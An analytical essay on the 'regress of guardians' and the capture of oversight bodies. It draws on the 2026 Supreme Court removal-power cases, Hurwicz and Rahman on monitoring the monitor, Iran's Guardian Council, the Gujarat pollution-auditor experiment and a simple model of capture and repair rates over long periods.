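Americans have been arguing over the same trade-off in regulatory agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. Congress gave its five commissioners seven-year terms, allowed no more than three from one party, and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and Congress went on to create dozens of agencies with a similar structure.

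In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and wrote only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, argues that the constitution gives executive power to one president, whom voters can hold accountable. Commissioners who enforce the law are using that power, so the president must be able to dismiss them. Otherwise, he argues, voters will not know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argues that insulating an agency from the president often just makes it more dependent on Congress rather than taking politics out of it, citing a 2001 article by Justice Kagan, one of the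 dissenters.

Justice Gorsuch also describes William Humphrey, the commissioner whose dismissal by President Franklin Roosevelt led to the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former Republican congressman who seems to have got the job through party loyalty, and perhaps through his connections with lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. If Gorsuch is right about him, the court's leading precedent for independent agencies used a rule meant for neutral experts to protect a man who seemed vulnerable to capture by both a faction and an industry.

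Justice Sotomayor argues in her dissent, which Kagan and Jackson joined, that Congress wanted such agencies to have some distance from the president so that nobody could turn them against political enemies or use them "to grant favors to allies". A president who can fire commissioners at will can also defeat the other safeguards. The limit on how many seats one party can hold means little if he dismisses every commissioner from the other party, and the FTC was down to two members by the time of the ruling. She adds that presidents already had plenty of influence, because they name the chair, shape the budget and can remove a commissioner who neglects her duties. The FTC's priorities had visibly shifted from one administration to the next.

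Gorsuch shares one of her worries. Congress let these agencies make rules and decide cases as well as enforce the law, perhaps because it believed that no president would control them. Now the president controls all three powers. Gorsuch would return the first two to Congress and the courts. Sotomayor doubts that Congress can take much back, since a president can veto a bill that tries.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled differently on the central bank, by five votes to four. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts held that the law protecting governors from dismissal without cause is constitutional, and that Cook should have been given an account of the evidence and a chance to answer it. The court left her in office while the litigation continues,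 but did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify firing her. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Trump promising "appropriate action immediately", so he may try to fire her again, this time following the procedure the court required.

Roberts warns in *Cook* that without a demanding standard, any alleged misstep could become a pretext for removal, and that a governor would have this in mind when deciding how to vote. An FTC commissioner would have the same worry. Roberts separates the two cases mainly by history, because the first national banks were also free of presidential control. That history does not show that other agencies need less protection, even if his reading of the constitution is sound. Sotomayor lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies that *Slaughter* may affect. After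 Fukushima, Japan moved its nuclear regulator further away from the officials who promote nuclear power. If *Slaughter* applies to the American commission, as Sotomayor expects, a president who wants more reactors can now dismiss commissioners who are slow to approve them.

Much of the disagreement depends on who the principal is. If it is the elected president, dismissal is how the principal corrects an unresponsive agent, and protection from dismissal produces the irremovable officials Michels described. If it is Congress or the public as a whole, the president is also the leader of a faction, and the one best placed to capture the agency. Neither side measures how often protected commissioners have served a party or an industry, or how often presidents would abuse the power to dismiss them at will. Mehmood's results suggest that a president's influence over appointments can affect decisions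 even without the threat of dismissal, but the old FTC was also subject to that influence because presidents chose its commissioners.

An elected president may change policy openly, so the power to dismiss is not itself capture. But if his commissioners quietly drop a case against a donor, voters will learn of it only if somebody inside the agency speaks up. The ABA Journal reports that Gillian Metzger, an administrative law expert at Columbia University, thinks the ruling is broad enough to give the president direct control over almost all federal employees. Sotomayor's list also includes the board that hears appeals from dismissed civil servants.

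## Ending the regress of guardians

Congress can protect a commissioner from the president, or it can let the president dismiss her. Under the first arrangement somebody else has to check the commissioner, and under the second somebody has to check the president. The regress of guardians is the claim that this never ends. It rests on three assumptions:

1. A guardian does its job only if somebody can catch and punish it for failing.
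2. Anyone who does the catching and punishing is a guardian too.
3. Guardians form a chain, so nobody oversees his own overseer, even indirectly.

If all three are true, no finite number of guardians is enough. The guardian at the top has no overseer, so he neglects his duty. The guardian below him then has nothing to fear and neglects hers, and so on down to the inspector at the reactor. Five levels of oversight would work no better than one. One overseer could watch several guardians, but Hurwicz points out that the capacity for guarding may still run out.

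The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes used this argument to defend absolute rule. In *Leviathan* (1651) he attacks the opinion that a sovereign is subject to the civil laws. Whoever sets the laws above the sovereign, he argues, also sets a judge above him with the power to punish him, and that judge is a new sovereign. There must then be a third to punish the second, and so on without end, until the commonwealth falls apart. Hobbes would rather leave the sovereign with no judge. Subjects then have no lawful remedy if the sovereign fails them, but Hobbes thought civil war was worse.

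The weak point in Hobbes's argument is his claim that a judge over the sovereign becomes a new sovereign. A court may have the power to annul a tax, but it cannot collect taxes and has no soldiers. When Poland's government refused to publish a ruling of the Constitutional Tribunal, the judges could not force it to. Hobbes could answer that the real sovereign is whoever decides whether people obey the court. That may be right, but in many countries officials, soldiers and voters all have some part in that decision, and none of them rules alone. Hurwicz notes that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues also disagreed with Hobbes about the need for an outside enforcer, stressing that members of a group can enforce rules on one another.

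### Hurwicz's ways out

Hurwicz approaches the problem through game theory, in which a situation is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only his own move. He disagrees with economists who conclude that an equilibrium enforces itself, because they consider only the moves that the rules allow, and real players can also cheat. He calls the game that includes cheating the "true game", and considers enforcement successful when illegal moves in it are less attractive than legal ones. A finite group of people can meet this definition without a top guardian if each of them would lose by cheating, given what the others do.

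The simplest way to do this is to replace the guard with a physical device. Hurwicz mentions car parks with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and tribes in Washington State that punished offenders by leaving them without a boat on an island too far out to swim from. Nobody can bribe the spikes, but somebody has to install them and could later remove them. They also suit only rules that need no judgement, since they would slash an ambulance's tyres too.

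Hurwicz puts more weight on "intervenors", his word for people whose ethics rule out corruption and who can also discourage it in others. To influence the guardians below him, an intervenor also needs power, money, charisma or public respect. Intervenors behave well with nobody above them, which contradicts the first assumption of the regress. Glaucon assumed that all the guardians in Plato's city would be like this. Hurwicz thinks intervenors may be rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. That assumes somebody can recognise an intervenor before giving him power. Candidates have a strong incentive to pretend to be intervenors, and a faction that controls the selection will prefer loyalty.

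A society without intervenors can still use elections. Suppose the inspectors and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. The inspectors are supposed to protect the voters, so the voters have a reason to vote the supervisors out. The next supervisors then have a reason to keep the inspectors honest. The voters need no guard above them here, because they would harm themselves by neglecting the job.

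Hurwicz assumes that voting is free. His argument also requires voters to find out what the inspectors did and to care enough to change their votes over it. Stigler thought they had little reason to find out. Voters are also poor guardians of a safeguard that protects a minority from the majority.

Ambition can sometimes motivate guardians who don't face election. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own supervisors. Unelected senior judicial officials then set up a sting that led to arrests and prosecutions. Hurwicz thinks they probably acted out of self-interest, because the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame. He doesn't name the agency, and his account doesn't show how often this happens.

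Ambition will lead the official to expose the ring only if his career depends on people outside it and exposing it is worth more to him than a share of the bribes. The people who reward him must also care whether his accusations are true. An official who depends on a party for promotion will do better by exposing the party's opponents, and may be willing to invent a case against them.

Hurwicz accepts that some rules have no workable arrangement for enforcing them. His example is Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which the authorities never managed to enforce.

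### Iran's circle of guards

Hurwicz also suggests bending the chain into a circle, which removes the third assumption. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1 and guard 3 watches guard 2, while guard 1 also watches guard 3. Hurwicz says the circle succeeds if watching produces truthful behaviour, which is a demanding condition. A guard who steals will be caught if the other two are honest, but if the other two are thieves, a guard who objects has to answer to a thief. Hurwicz notes, in defining enforcement, that a normally law-abiding person may not gain from obeying the rules when everyone else breaks them. A circle can therefore sustain dishonesty among the guards as well as honesty.

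Iran's constitution contains a circle of this kind. Its Guardian Council vets candidates for the Assembly of Experts, a popularly elected body of 88 clerics that chooses the Supreme Leader and can dismiss him. The Leader appoints six of the Council's twelve members. Parliament elects the other six from a list drawn up by the head of the judiciary, whom the Leader also appoints. The Council vets candidates for parliament too, so the Leader and the Council have much control over who fills those six seats as well.

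The Council has kept prominent critics and moderates out of the Assembly. It barred Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the republic's founder, from the 2016 election. In 2024 it barred Hassan Rouhani, a former president who had sat in the Assembly for many years, and left 144 candidates competing for 88 seats. The Assembly never publicly moved against Ali Khamenei during his more than 36 years as Supreme Leader.

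An air strike killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, at the start of an American and Israeli bombing campaign. On 8 March the Assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. *Iran picks Khamenei's son as next supreme leader, Fars says* (Sykes, 2026) calls this the first hereditary succession since the 1979 revolution overthrew the monarchy.

The Assembly may not have chosen freely. *Iran's new leader, still silent, was elevated by the Revolutionary Guards* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) credits the choice to the Guards, the elite branch of Iran's armed forces. *Iran announces Khamenei's son Mojtaba as country's new supreme leader* (Iran International, 2026) also describes pressure from the Guards, though the outlet opposes the government and the Assembly announced a "decisive vote". *Iran Sends Message Of 'Defiance' By Picking Mojtaba Khamenei* (RFE/RL) presents the choice as one of continuity,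 which many clerics may have wanted in wartime even without pressure.

The appointments have continued as before. Xinhua's *Iran's supreme leader reappoints Mohseni-Ejei as judiciary chief* (2026) reports that in July the new Leader gave the head of the judiciary a second five-year term, so his father's appointee will keep drawing up the list for half the Council. It is less clear who really governs. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reports that a group of military, religious and civilian figures had led decision-making since the father's death, and that the son had not appeared in public by July.

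Each body in Iran's circle has power over another, but the bodies have mostly used it to protect one another's positions. Voters take part at only two points, and both times they choose from candidates the Council has approved. The circle also gave the clerics little protection from the Guards, who were not part of the vetting and had the weapons.

A circle of guardians doesn't have to work this way. Hurwicz's voters are in one too, because they indirectly oversee the inspectors who guard them. But in his circle the public is one of the guards, and no other guard decides whom it may vote for.

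### Paying only for the right answer

All of these arrangements fail if nobody can tell whether the guardian did its work. Rahman (2010) illustrates this problem in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* with a story about a restaurant. Ann, the owner, is too busy to compare the money in the till with the bills every night, so she hires Bob to do it. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without opening the till. A bonus for reporting a match has the same flaw. Paying him the same whatever he reports removes the incentive to lie but gives him no reason to count the money.

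In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes some money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports a match.

Suppose that Bob would give up $1 to avoid the effort of counting, and that Ann leaves the till alone on 90% of nights. She pays *k*/0.9 dollars for a correct report of a match and *k*/0.1 dollars for a correct report of a mismatch, where *k* is a number she chooses. If Bob counts, he is always right and earns on average

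0.9 × *k*/0.9 + 0.1 × *k*/0.1 = 2*k*.

If he doesn't count and reports a match every night, he is right 90% of the time. He earns *k* on average and saves $1 of effort, so idling is worth 1 + *k*. Reporting a mismatch every night is worth the same, because the higher payment exactly makes up for being right less often. Counting is therefore better whenever 2*k* is more than 1 + *k*, which means whenever *k* is more than 1. (Rahman's own example sets *k* at 1, which leaves the checker indifferent.) If Ann sets *k* at 1.5, she pays $1.67 for a correct match and $15 for a correct mismatch:

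| What Bob does | Average pay | Effort saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports the truth | $3.00 | $0 | $3.00 |
| Always reports a match | $1.50 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Always reports a mismatch | $1.50 | $1.00 | $2.50 |

Ann could recover some of this money by lowering Bob's basic wage, since a fixed deduction doesn't affect which choice is best for him. She can also test him less often, but then she has to pay more for each success. If she takes money on only 1% of nights, she has to pay $150 for a correct mismatch. Rahman acknowledges that these rewards grow without limit as tests become rarer, and that real employers cannot pay unlimited amounts.

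The contract shortens the chain of guardians because Ann already knows the right answer and doesn't need a second checker to watch Bob. Rahman also proves that Ann can make it unprofitable for Bob to depart from his instructions in any way she could detect from his reports. If she could never detect a departure, whatever anyone else did, his reports must be just as informative as before. For instance, Bob might weigh the coins when she told him to count them. Nobody needs to stop him as long as weighing reveals every theft that counting would.

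Many organisations already use planted tests. Rahman's examples include fake bomb images on American airport inspectors' screens, and investigators who smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the patrols. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near their own officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

In the restaurant version, however, if a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob earns nothing for truthfully reporting the mismatch. Rahman's formal model avoids this problem because workers who expect an honest check don't cheat unless the owner has secretly told them to. Real guardians do meet real offenders, so a guardian's principal should base its pay only on cases whose answer is certain. These should include clean cases as well as planted offences, because otherwise the guardian could pass every test by always reporting an offence.

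### Collusion and the honest owner

The contract fails if somebody tells Bob which nights are tests. He can then give the right answer and earn $3 without the $1 of effort it takes to count, so he would pay up to $1 a night for the tip. Rahman calls this a notable weakness. In his model the owner tests a monitor by secretly telling a worker to slack off, and both can avoid effort if the worker reveals his instructions. The owner can adjust the rewards so that the worker would rather mislead the monitor, but cannot stop the monitor from buying the information. Rahman thinks adding a second worker would allow a contract that resists collusion.

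A real thief can undermine planted tests more than an informant can. Suppose a waiter steals $200, tells Bob and offers him half. Bob now knows the missing money probably isn't a test. He reports a match, collects $1.67 from Ann for the "right" answer and takes $100 from the waiter. Planted tests are therefore better at preventing laziness than corruption, because an offender can identify himself to the guardian.

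The principal can respond by planting the bribe as well. Some police departments set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would ask for protection money. An officer who knows about this has to suspect any offer is a trap. This would be harder to do with a nuclear regulator, whose staff have known the operator's engineers for years and would notice a stranger.

Bob also has to trust Ann, because she owes him $15 when he correctly reports a mismatch, and only she knows whether she took the money. If she can deny taking it and keep the $15, Bob will soon stop counting. Rahman assumes that the owner is bound by the contract and that the secret instructions can later be verified. Ann could get close to this by leaving a sealed note with somebody else before Bob starts work.

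Rahman also describes a version with two workers in which all rewards and penalties pass between the monitor and the workers. Because the owner, or principal, never pays anything, she has no financial reason to lie, and Rahman concludes that "nobody needs to monitor the principal". But a principal can have other motives. For example, a legislature that would rather not know that a reactor is unsafe can stop planting tests or ignore the failures. Rahman's contract removes the need for an endless chain of monitors, but it still requires a principal who wants the truth.

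### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best field test of these ideas comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, a court-ordered scheme required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution in three seasons each year and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, so a reputation for leniency helped an auditor win business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors skipped some of the measurements. A Harvard teaching case by the HKS Case Program (2016) quotes an official who had a "gut feeling" that something was wrong with the reports but no proof. Plant owners sued to end the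 scheme, arguing that the board never used the reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with the board on 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system with four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant could not replace him.
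- **Central payment.** A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

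The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges re-check a sample of these plants too. Auditors had reported that 7% of them exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants just below the limit, where the re-checks found only 19%. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which makes sense if the auditors were inventing a safe number to avoid the cost of a real measurement.

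The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, across all the pollutants. Better auditors don't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. But auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

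Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than that of plants under the old system. In a shorter summary, Duflo and colleagues put the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution. Most of it also came from the dirtiest plants, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping these readings because the plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

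The experiment cannot show which of the four parts caused the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. Paying auditors centrally does little if plants can still choose a lenient one, and re-checks do little if auditors still win customers by being lenient.

Some evidence bears on pay and re-checks separately. At plants under the new system, reported pollution had been falling from season to season, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after the colleges re-checked one of their clients among those plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have caused the changes. But auditors under the new system already reported more pollution in the first year, before accuracy pay began, so some combination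 of the other three parts must have worked without it.

Duflo and colleagues describe re-checks as a good substitute for Rahman's planted tests. Re-checks are more practical, since no one has to pollute deliberately to test an auditor. But they bring back part of the regress, because the researchers had to trust the colleges that did them, whereas Ann knows what she took from the till. That trust was reasonable, because the colleges could not compete to audit these plants and the researchers wanted accurate data for their own purposes. In Hurwicz's terms, the experiment had something like intervenors at the top. It also lasted only two years, which gave plants little time to win over the people doing the re-checks.

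The reform outlasted the experiment, at least on paper. According to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*, the board's leaders approved changes in 2012, and a revised scheme of January 2015 provided for random allocation, a set fee and re-checks. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also reports that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment. It is harder to say whether auditors have stayed honest, because the requirement doesn't show that officials assign them fairly, and a plant could bribe an official to send it a friendly auditor.

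### Giving the public a seat

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a different kind of check in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They think regulators often achieve more by cooperating with firms than by fighting them, but that a close relationship also makes capture easier. Their proposal, called tripartism, would give a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat at negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. In a unionised factory, the workers' elected safety representatives could fill this role.

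A firm that wants silence then has to win over the group as well as the agency. The firm from Laffont and Tirole's model has $10 million at stake and spends two dollars to give anyone a benefit worth one. If the agency will stay silent for favours worth $3 million, the firm spends $6 million and comes out $4 million ahead. If the group has the same information and also wants favours worth $3 million, silencing both costs $12 million, and the firm is better off letting the truth come out.

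Firms can also capture public-interest groups. A group's leaders may accept donations from firms, or soften their criticism to stay on good terms with the people they negotiate with. Safety representatives may keep quiet about a hazard because they fear the factory will close.

Ayres and Braithwaite expected this objection and proposed making the seat contestable, so that a rival group can try to take it from one that has become too lenient. They would also give the information to all the group's members, making it harder for leaders to hide a deal. The result resembles a circle of guards that outsiders can join, unlike the one in Iran.

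Somebody still has to decide which group gets the seat. If the agency decides, it can choose a compliant one, and if any group can claim a seat, the firm can set up its own. Even an honest group may sometimes prefer to stay silent, like the residents in Laffont and Tirole's model who didn't want the legislature to learn that a firm had high costs. Contestability also requires rival groups, and by Olson's reasoning, few people will pay for even one group to watch an obscure regulator, let alone a second to watch the first.

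## How the risk of capture adds up over a long life

The Gujarat experiment lasted two years. Over several centuries, even a guardian with accurate auditors and a watchful public-interest group will probably be captured at least once. The harm then depends on how often this happens and how long each capture lasts.

### Sound years and captured years

Suppose a guardian is always either sound or captured. Each year there is a chance *c* that somebody captures a sound guardian (the capture rate) and a chance *r* that somebody restores a captured one (the repair rate). In the long run, captures and repairs must balance. If the guardian spends a share *s* of its time captured, then

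(1 − *s*) × *c* = *s* × *r*, which gives *s* = *c*/(*c* + *r*).

Nobody has measured these rates, so the figures here are only illustrations. With a capture rate of 1% a year and a repair rate of 10% a year, the guardian spends 9% of its time captured. Now suppose its founders entrench it against interference, which halves the capture rate to 0.5%. A captor inherits the same protections, so the repair rate falls to 1% and the average capture lasts a hundred years instead of ten. The entrenched guardian spends 33% of its time captured.

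The founders might never notice their mistake. The table gives the chance that a guardian that started out sound is captured some years later:

| Years since founding | Ordinary (*c* = 1%, *r* = 10%) | Entrenched (*c* = 0.5%, *r* = 1%) | Beyond repair (*c* = 0.5%, *r* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| 50 | 9% | 18% | 22% |
| 100 | 9% | 26% | 39% |
| Long run | 9% | 33% | 100% |

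The entrenched guardian is slightly safer than the ordinary one for the first 18 years, then less safe by a growing margin. If nobody can ever repair a guardian, it will eventually be captured and stay captured, however low the capture rate.

Entrenchment may not even halve the capture rate, because it could make a guardian safer from factions but less safe from industry. Faure-Grimaud and Martimort, in *Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator*, find that independence protects a regulator's policy from swings at elections but makes it more expensive to prevent the regulated firm from capturing the regulator.

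### When a permanent guardian is worth having

A guardian that is sometimes captured can still be better than none. Suppose the yearly chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 0.2% with no guardian, 0.02% under a sound one and 0.4% under a captured one. A captured guardian could be worse than none because people who believe that somebody is guarding them take fewer precautions of their own, or because the captor uses the guardian's powers to stop anyone else from stepping in. The average chance of catastrophe with a guardian is

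0.02% × (1 − *s*) + 0.4% × *s*,

which is below 0.2% only if *s* is less than 0.18/0.38, or about 47%. Equivalently, the capture rate has to be less than nine-tenths of the repair rate. Both the ordinary guardian (an average of 0.055% a year) and the entrenched one (0.147%) pass this test.

The threshold depends heavily on how much harm a captured guardian does. If the chance of catastrophe under a captured guardian is 2% instead of 0.4%, the threshold drops to 9%. The ordinary guardian then neither raises nor lowers the risk, and the entrenched one is far worse than having no guardian. If a captured guardian is merely useless, so that the chance is the same 0.2% as with no guardian, any guardian that is sound some of the time reduces the risk. Founders therefore have more reason to worry about capture when they give a guardian an army or a monopoly on some dangerous technology than when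 they give it a team of inspectors.

This calculation assumes that the guardian changes state many times before a catastrophe happens. If catastrophe is not rare compared with those changes, the long-run average is misleading. Call the yearly chance of catastrophe *a* under a sound guardian and *b* under a captured one. For a guardian that starts out sound, the average wait for a catastrophe is approximately

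(*b* + *c* + *r*)/(*ab* + *ar* + *bc*) years.

For the ordinary guardian this gives 1,875 years, close to the 1,833 that the simple average implies. For the entrenched guardian it gives 833 years instead of 682. The gap is larger because the 0.4% chance of catastrophe is no longer tiny compared with the 1% repair rate, and the simple average leaves out the guardian's long sound period at the start.

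The simple average can give the wrong answer for a guardian that nobody can repair. If its capture rate is 0.01% a year, the average wait for a catastrophe is about 3,400 years, compared with 500 years with no guardian, because a catastrophe will probably happen before anyone captures it. Yet the guardian seems to fail the test, because in the long run it is captured 100% of the time. On these numbers, such a guardian is worth having if its capture rate is below about 0.36% a year. No human institution has shown that it can stay as far below this threshold as the guardian in this example, although an AI system that preserved its goals indefinitely might.

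### Do regulators age into capture?

The model also assumes that a guardian is as easy to capture in its third year as in its three-hundredth. The American political scientist Marver Bernstein argued instead, in his 1955 book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, that regulatory agencies have a life cycle. A reform movement demands a regulator, which begins its work with energy and public support. The movement then loses interest, and the ageing regulator is left alone with the industry, becomes set in its ways and ends up protecting the firms it was meant to restrain. In the model's terms, the capture rate rises with age and the repair rate falls to zero.

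Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, studied eight regulatory agencies over their whole lives and found that they did not become more captured or rigid as they aged, and did not necessarily lose political support.

Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, accepts that an agency drifts towards industry when the public stops voting on its issue, but argues that the drift can reverse if a mass movement again rewards politicians for reviving the agency. Weingast tested this through budgets, reasoning that an agency needs more money to serve scattered consumers than to serve an organised industry, so its appropriations should show which group Congress wants it to help. The budgets fitted this theory better than Bernstein's in four of five regulatory areas, including workplace safety and nuclear power. None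 of the theories fitted the Food and Drug Administration.

Both studies are small, and budgets are an indirect sign of capture. A sample of eight agencies is too small to rule out a slow increase in the capture rate, but it still counts against Bernstein's account, which described a regular pattern of decay that should show up even in a small sample. Weingast's result matters more for the model because it suggests that an old regulator's repair rate is above zero.

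There are theoretical reasons to expect the risk of capture to rise somewhat as an agency ages. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort 1999) models capture as growing out of repeated dealings between an agency and an interest group. A new regulator has had no time to build such a relationship. But once the two sides know each other well, another century may not add much to the risk.

Politicians also seem to become less likely to abolish an agency after its first few years. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. The yearly risk of abolition rose until about five years after an agency started work, then declined. They argue that it rose at first because abolition is costly, so politicians wait to see whether an agency fails, and failures are rare enough that this takes time. Abolition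 isn't the same as repair, but the later decline suggests that a guardian captured in old age may be harder to replace than one captured in its first decade.

### Constitutions, states and empires

Few regulators are more than a century old, so evidence about longer periods must come from other institutions. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) tracked the constitutions of nearly every independent state from 1789 to 2006. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50. If the risk of ending had been constant, about 15% would have reached 50, so the risk seems to fall a little with age. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) includes a passage from the same researchers' later book, which describes a risk that peaks at age 15 and falls by about a quarter by age 50.

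That decline could happen even if no constitution gets stronger. Suppose half of all constitutions face a 10% risk of death every year and the other half 1%. The average risk starts at 5.5% but falls to 2.2% among those that survive 20 years, because most of the fragile ones are gone. Noahpinion (2014), an economics blog, similarly argues that whether surviving many shocks shows a country is resilient depends on what makes countries collapse.

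In the same study, a constitution that was easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was hard to amend. Elkins and his colleagues argue that ambitious leaders who cannot amend a constitution tend to replace it. In 1937 Brazil's president Getúlio Vargas, whom the constitution barred from re-election, declared it void and issued another.

But a constitution can survive while a safeguard inside it does not. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia later got their constitutions amended so that they could run again. Flexibility probably does help constitutions survive, but partly because it lets leaders remove whatever is in their way. Mexico's 1917 constitution kept its ban on re-electing presidents because, according to the study, the document was so widely admired that no president successfully defied it.

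Some states have lasted much longer than any constitution. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, argues in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, whose effect depends on what is happening inside the society. By contrast, *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found no sign that an empire's risk of ending changes with age. Its 168 empires lasted 298 years on average, and their lifespans closely fit a constant risk of about 0.34% a year. An earlier study of some forty ancient empires had reached the same conclusion.

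The two results may differ because they depend on what researchers count as the end of a state. Ciliberti's data treat the Roman and Byzantine empires as one state but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), which describes the main data behind the ageing result, warns that an "end" can mean anything from the collapse of a whole society to a change of ruling family. But both studies point to a roughly constant risk after the first two centuries, and those later years matter most for a very old guardian.

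Ageing might also slow recovery. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports the researchers' example of the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, which recovered more slowly from each successive crisis. In the model, this would mean a falling repair rate.

None of these studies measures capture over centuries. A captured court can outlive the faction that captured it, and an honest inspectorate can disappear with the state that created it. A constant capture rate is a reasonable first assumption, since the only direct evidence, from American regulators, shows no clear effect of age. If the rate instead climbs from 0.5% to 2%, the share of time spent captured rises from 5% to a tolerable 17% when the repair rate is 10%. When the repair rate is 1%, the share rises from 33% to 67%, well past the break-even point of 47%. Quick repair can therefore keep the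 time spent captured tolerable even if capture becomes more likely with age, as Bernstein argued.

### Expiry, review, rotation and removal

Founders can try to raise the repair rate by giving a guardian an expiry date, scheduling reviews of it, rotating its members or letting somebody dismiss them in an emergency. Each remedy also gives opponents of a sound guardian a chance to capture or abolish it. The share of time a guardian spends captured depends only on the ratio of *c* to *r*, so a remedy that doubles both rates leaves that share unchanged, because captures last half as long but happen twice as often.

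Thomas Jefferson made the best-known proposal for an expiry date in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that every constitution, and most other laws, should expire after nineteen years. He calculated that by then most of the adults alive when a constitution was adopted would be dead, and he believed they had no right to bind their successors. Elkins and colleagues object that frequent rewriting lets opportunistic elites redesign institutions for short-term advantage, and that citizens need time to learn what a constitution requires before they can defend it. They note that France is one of the few countries to have stayed democratic while replacing its constitution periodically.

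Expiry is especially risky for a safeguard because opponents can end it just by preventing a vote to renew it. By Olson's logic, the few people a guardian restrains are better at organising to block renewal than the many it protects are at campaigning for it. A scheduled review instead keeps the guardian in place unless a majority votes to change it, but this also makes a captured guardian harder to remove.

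Suppose a legislature reviews the entrenched guardian every 20 years, and each review has an even chance of restoring it if it is captured. The yearly repair rate rises from 1% to about 3.5%, and the share of time spent captured falls from 33% to 12.5%. Suppose also that each review carries a 10% chance that opponents abolish a sound guardian, and that it takes 50 years on average to create another sound one. The civilisation then has no guardian 18% of the time, but the average chance of catastrophe still falls from 0.147% to 0.091% a year. If nobody ever creates another guardian, the yearly chance of catastrophe eventually settles at 0.2%, and the civilisation would have been better off without reviews.

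The outcome depends heavily on whether abolition is permanent. Carpenter and Lewis consider it virtually impossible to recreate the same agency after terminating it. They also describe two abolitions. Congress closed the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989, after a crisis among the savings institutions it supervised, and gave its duties to other bodies. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. Republican leaders spoke of saving money, but many in the party resented the office for moving into areas such as health care. A law that let a guardian close only after a successor had started work would still have allowed the first abolition but made the second less attractive.

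In Norway, members of parliament can propose a constitutional amendment in one term but cannot vote on it until after the next election, The Local reports. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton credit the Norwegian constitution's 200-year life mainly to how easy it is to change. The delay also holds up amendments proposed in good faith, but it gives voters a chance to react before a faction can rewrite the rules. It would not stop a faction that stays popular. A similar rule would have made Fidesz wait until 2014 to change Hungary's constitution, but Fidesz won another two-thirds majority that year.

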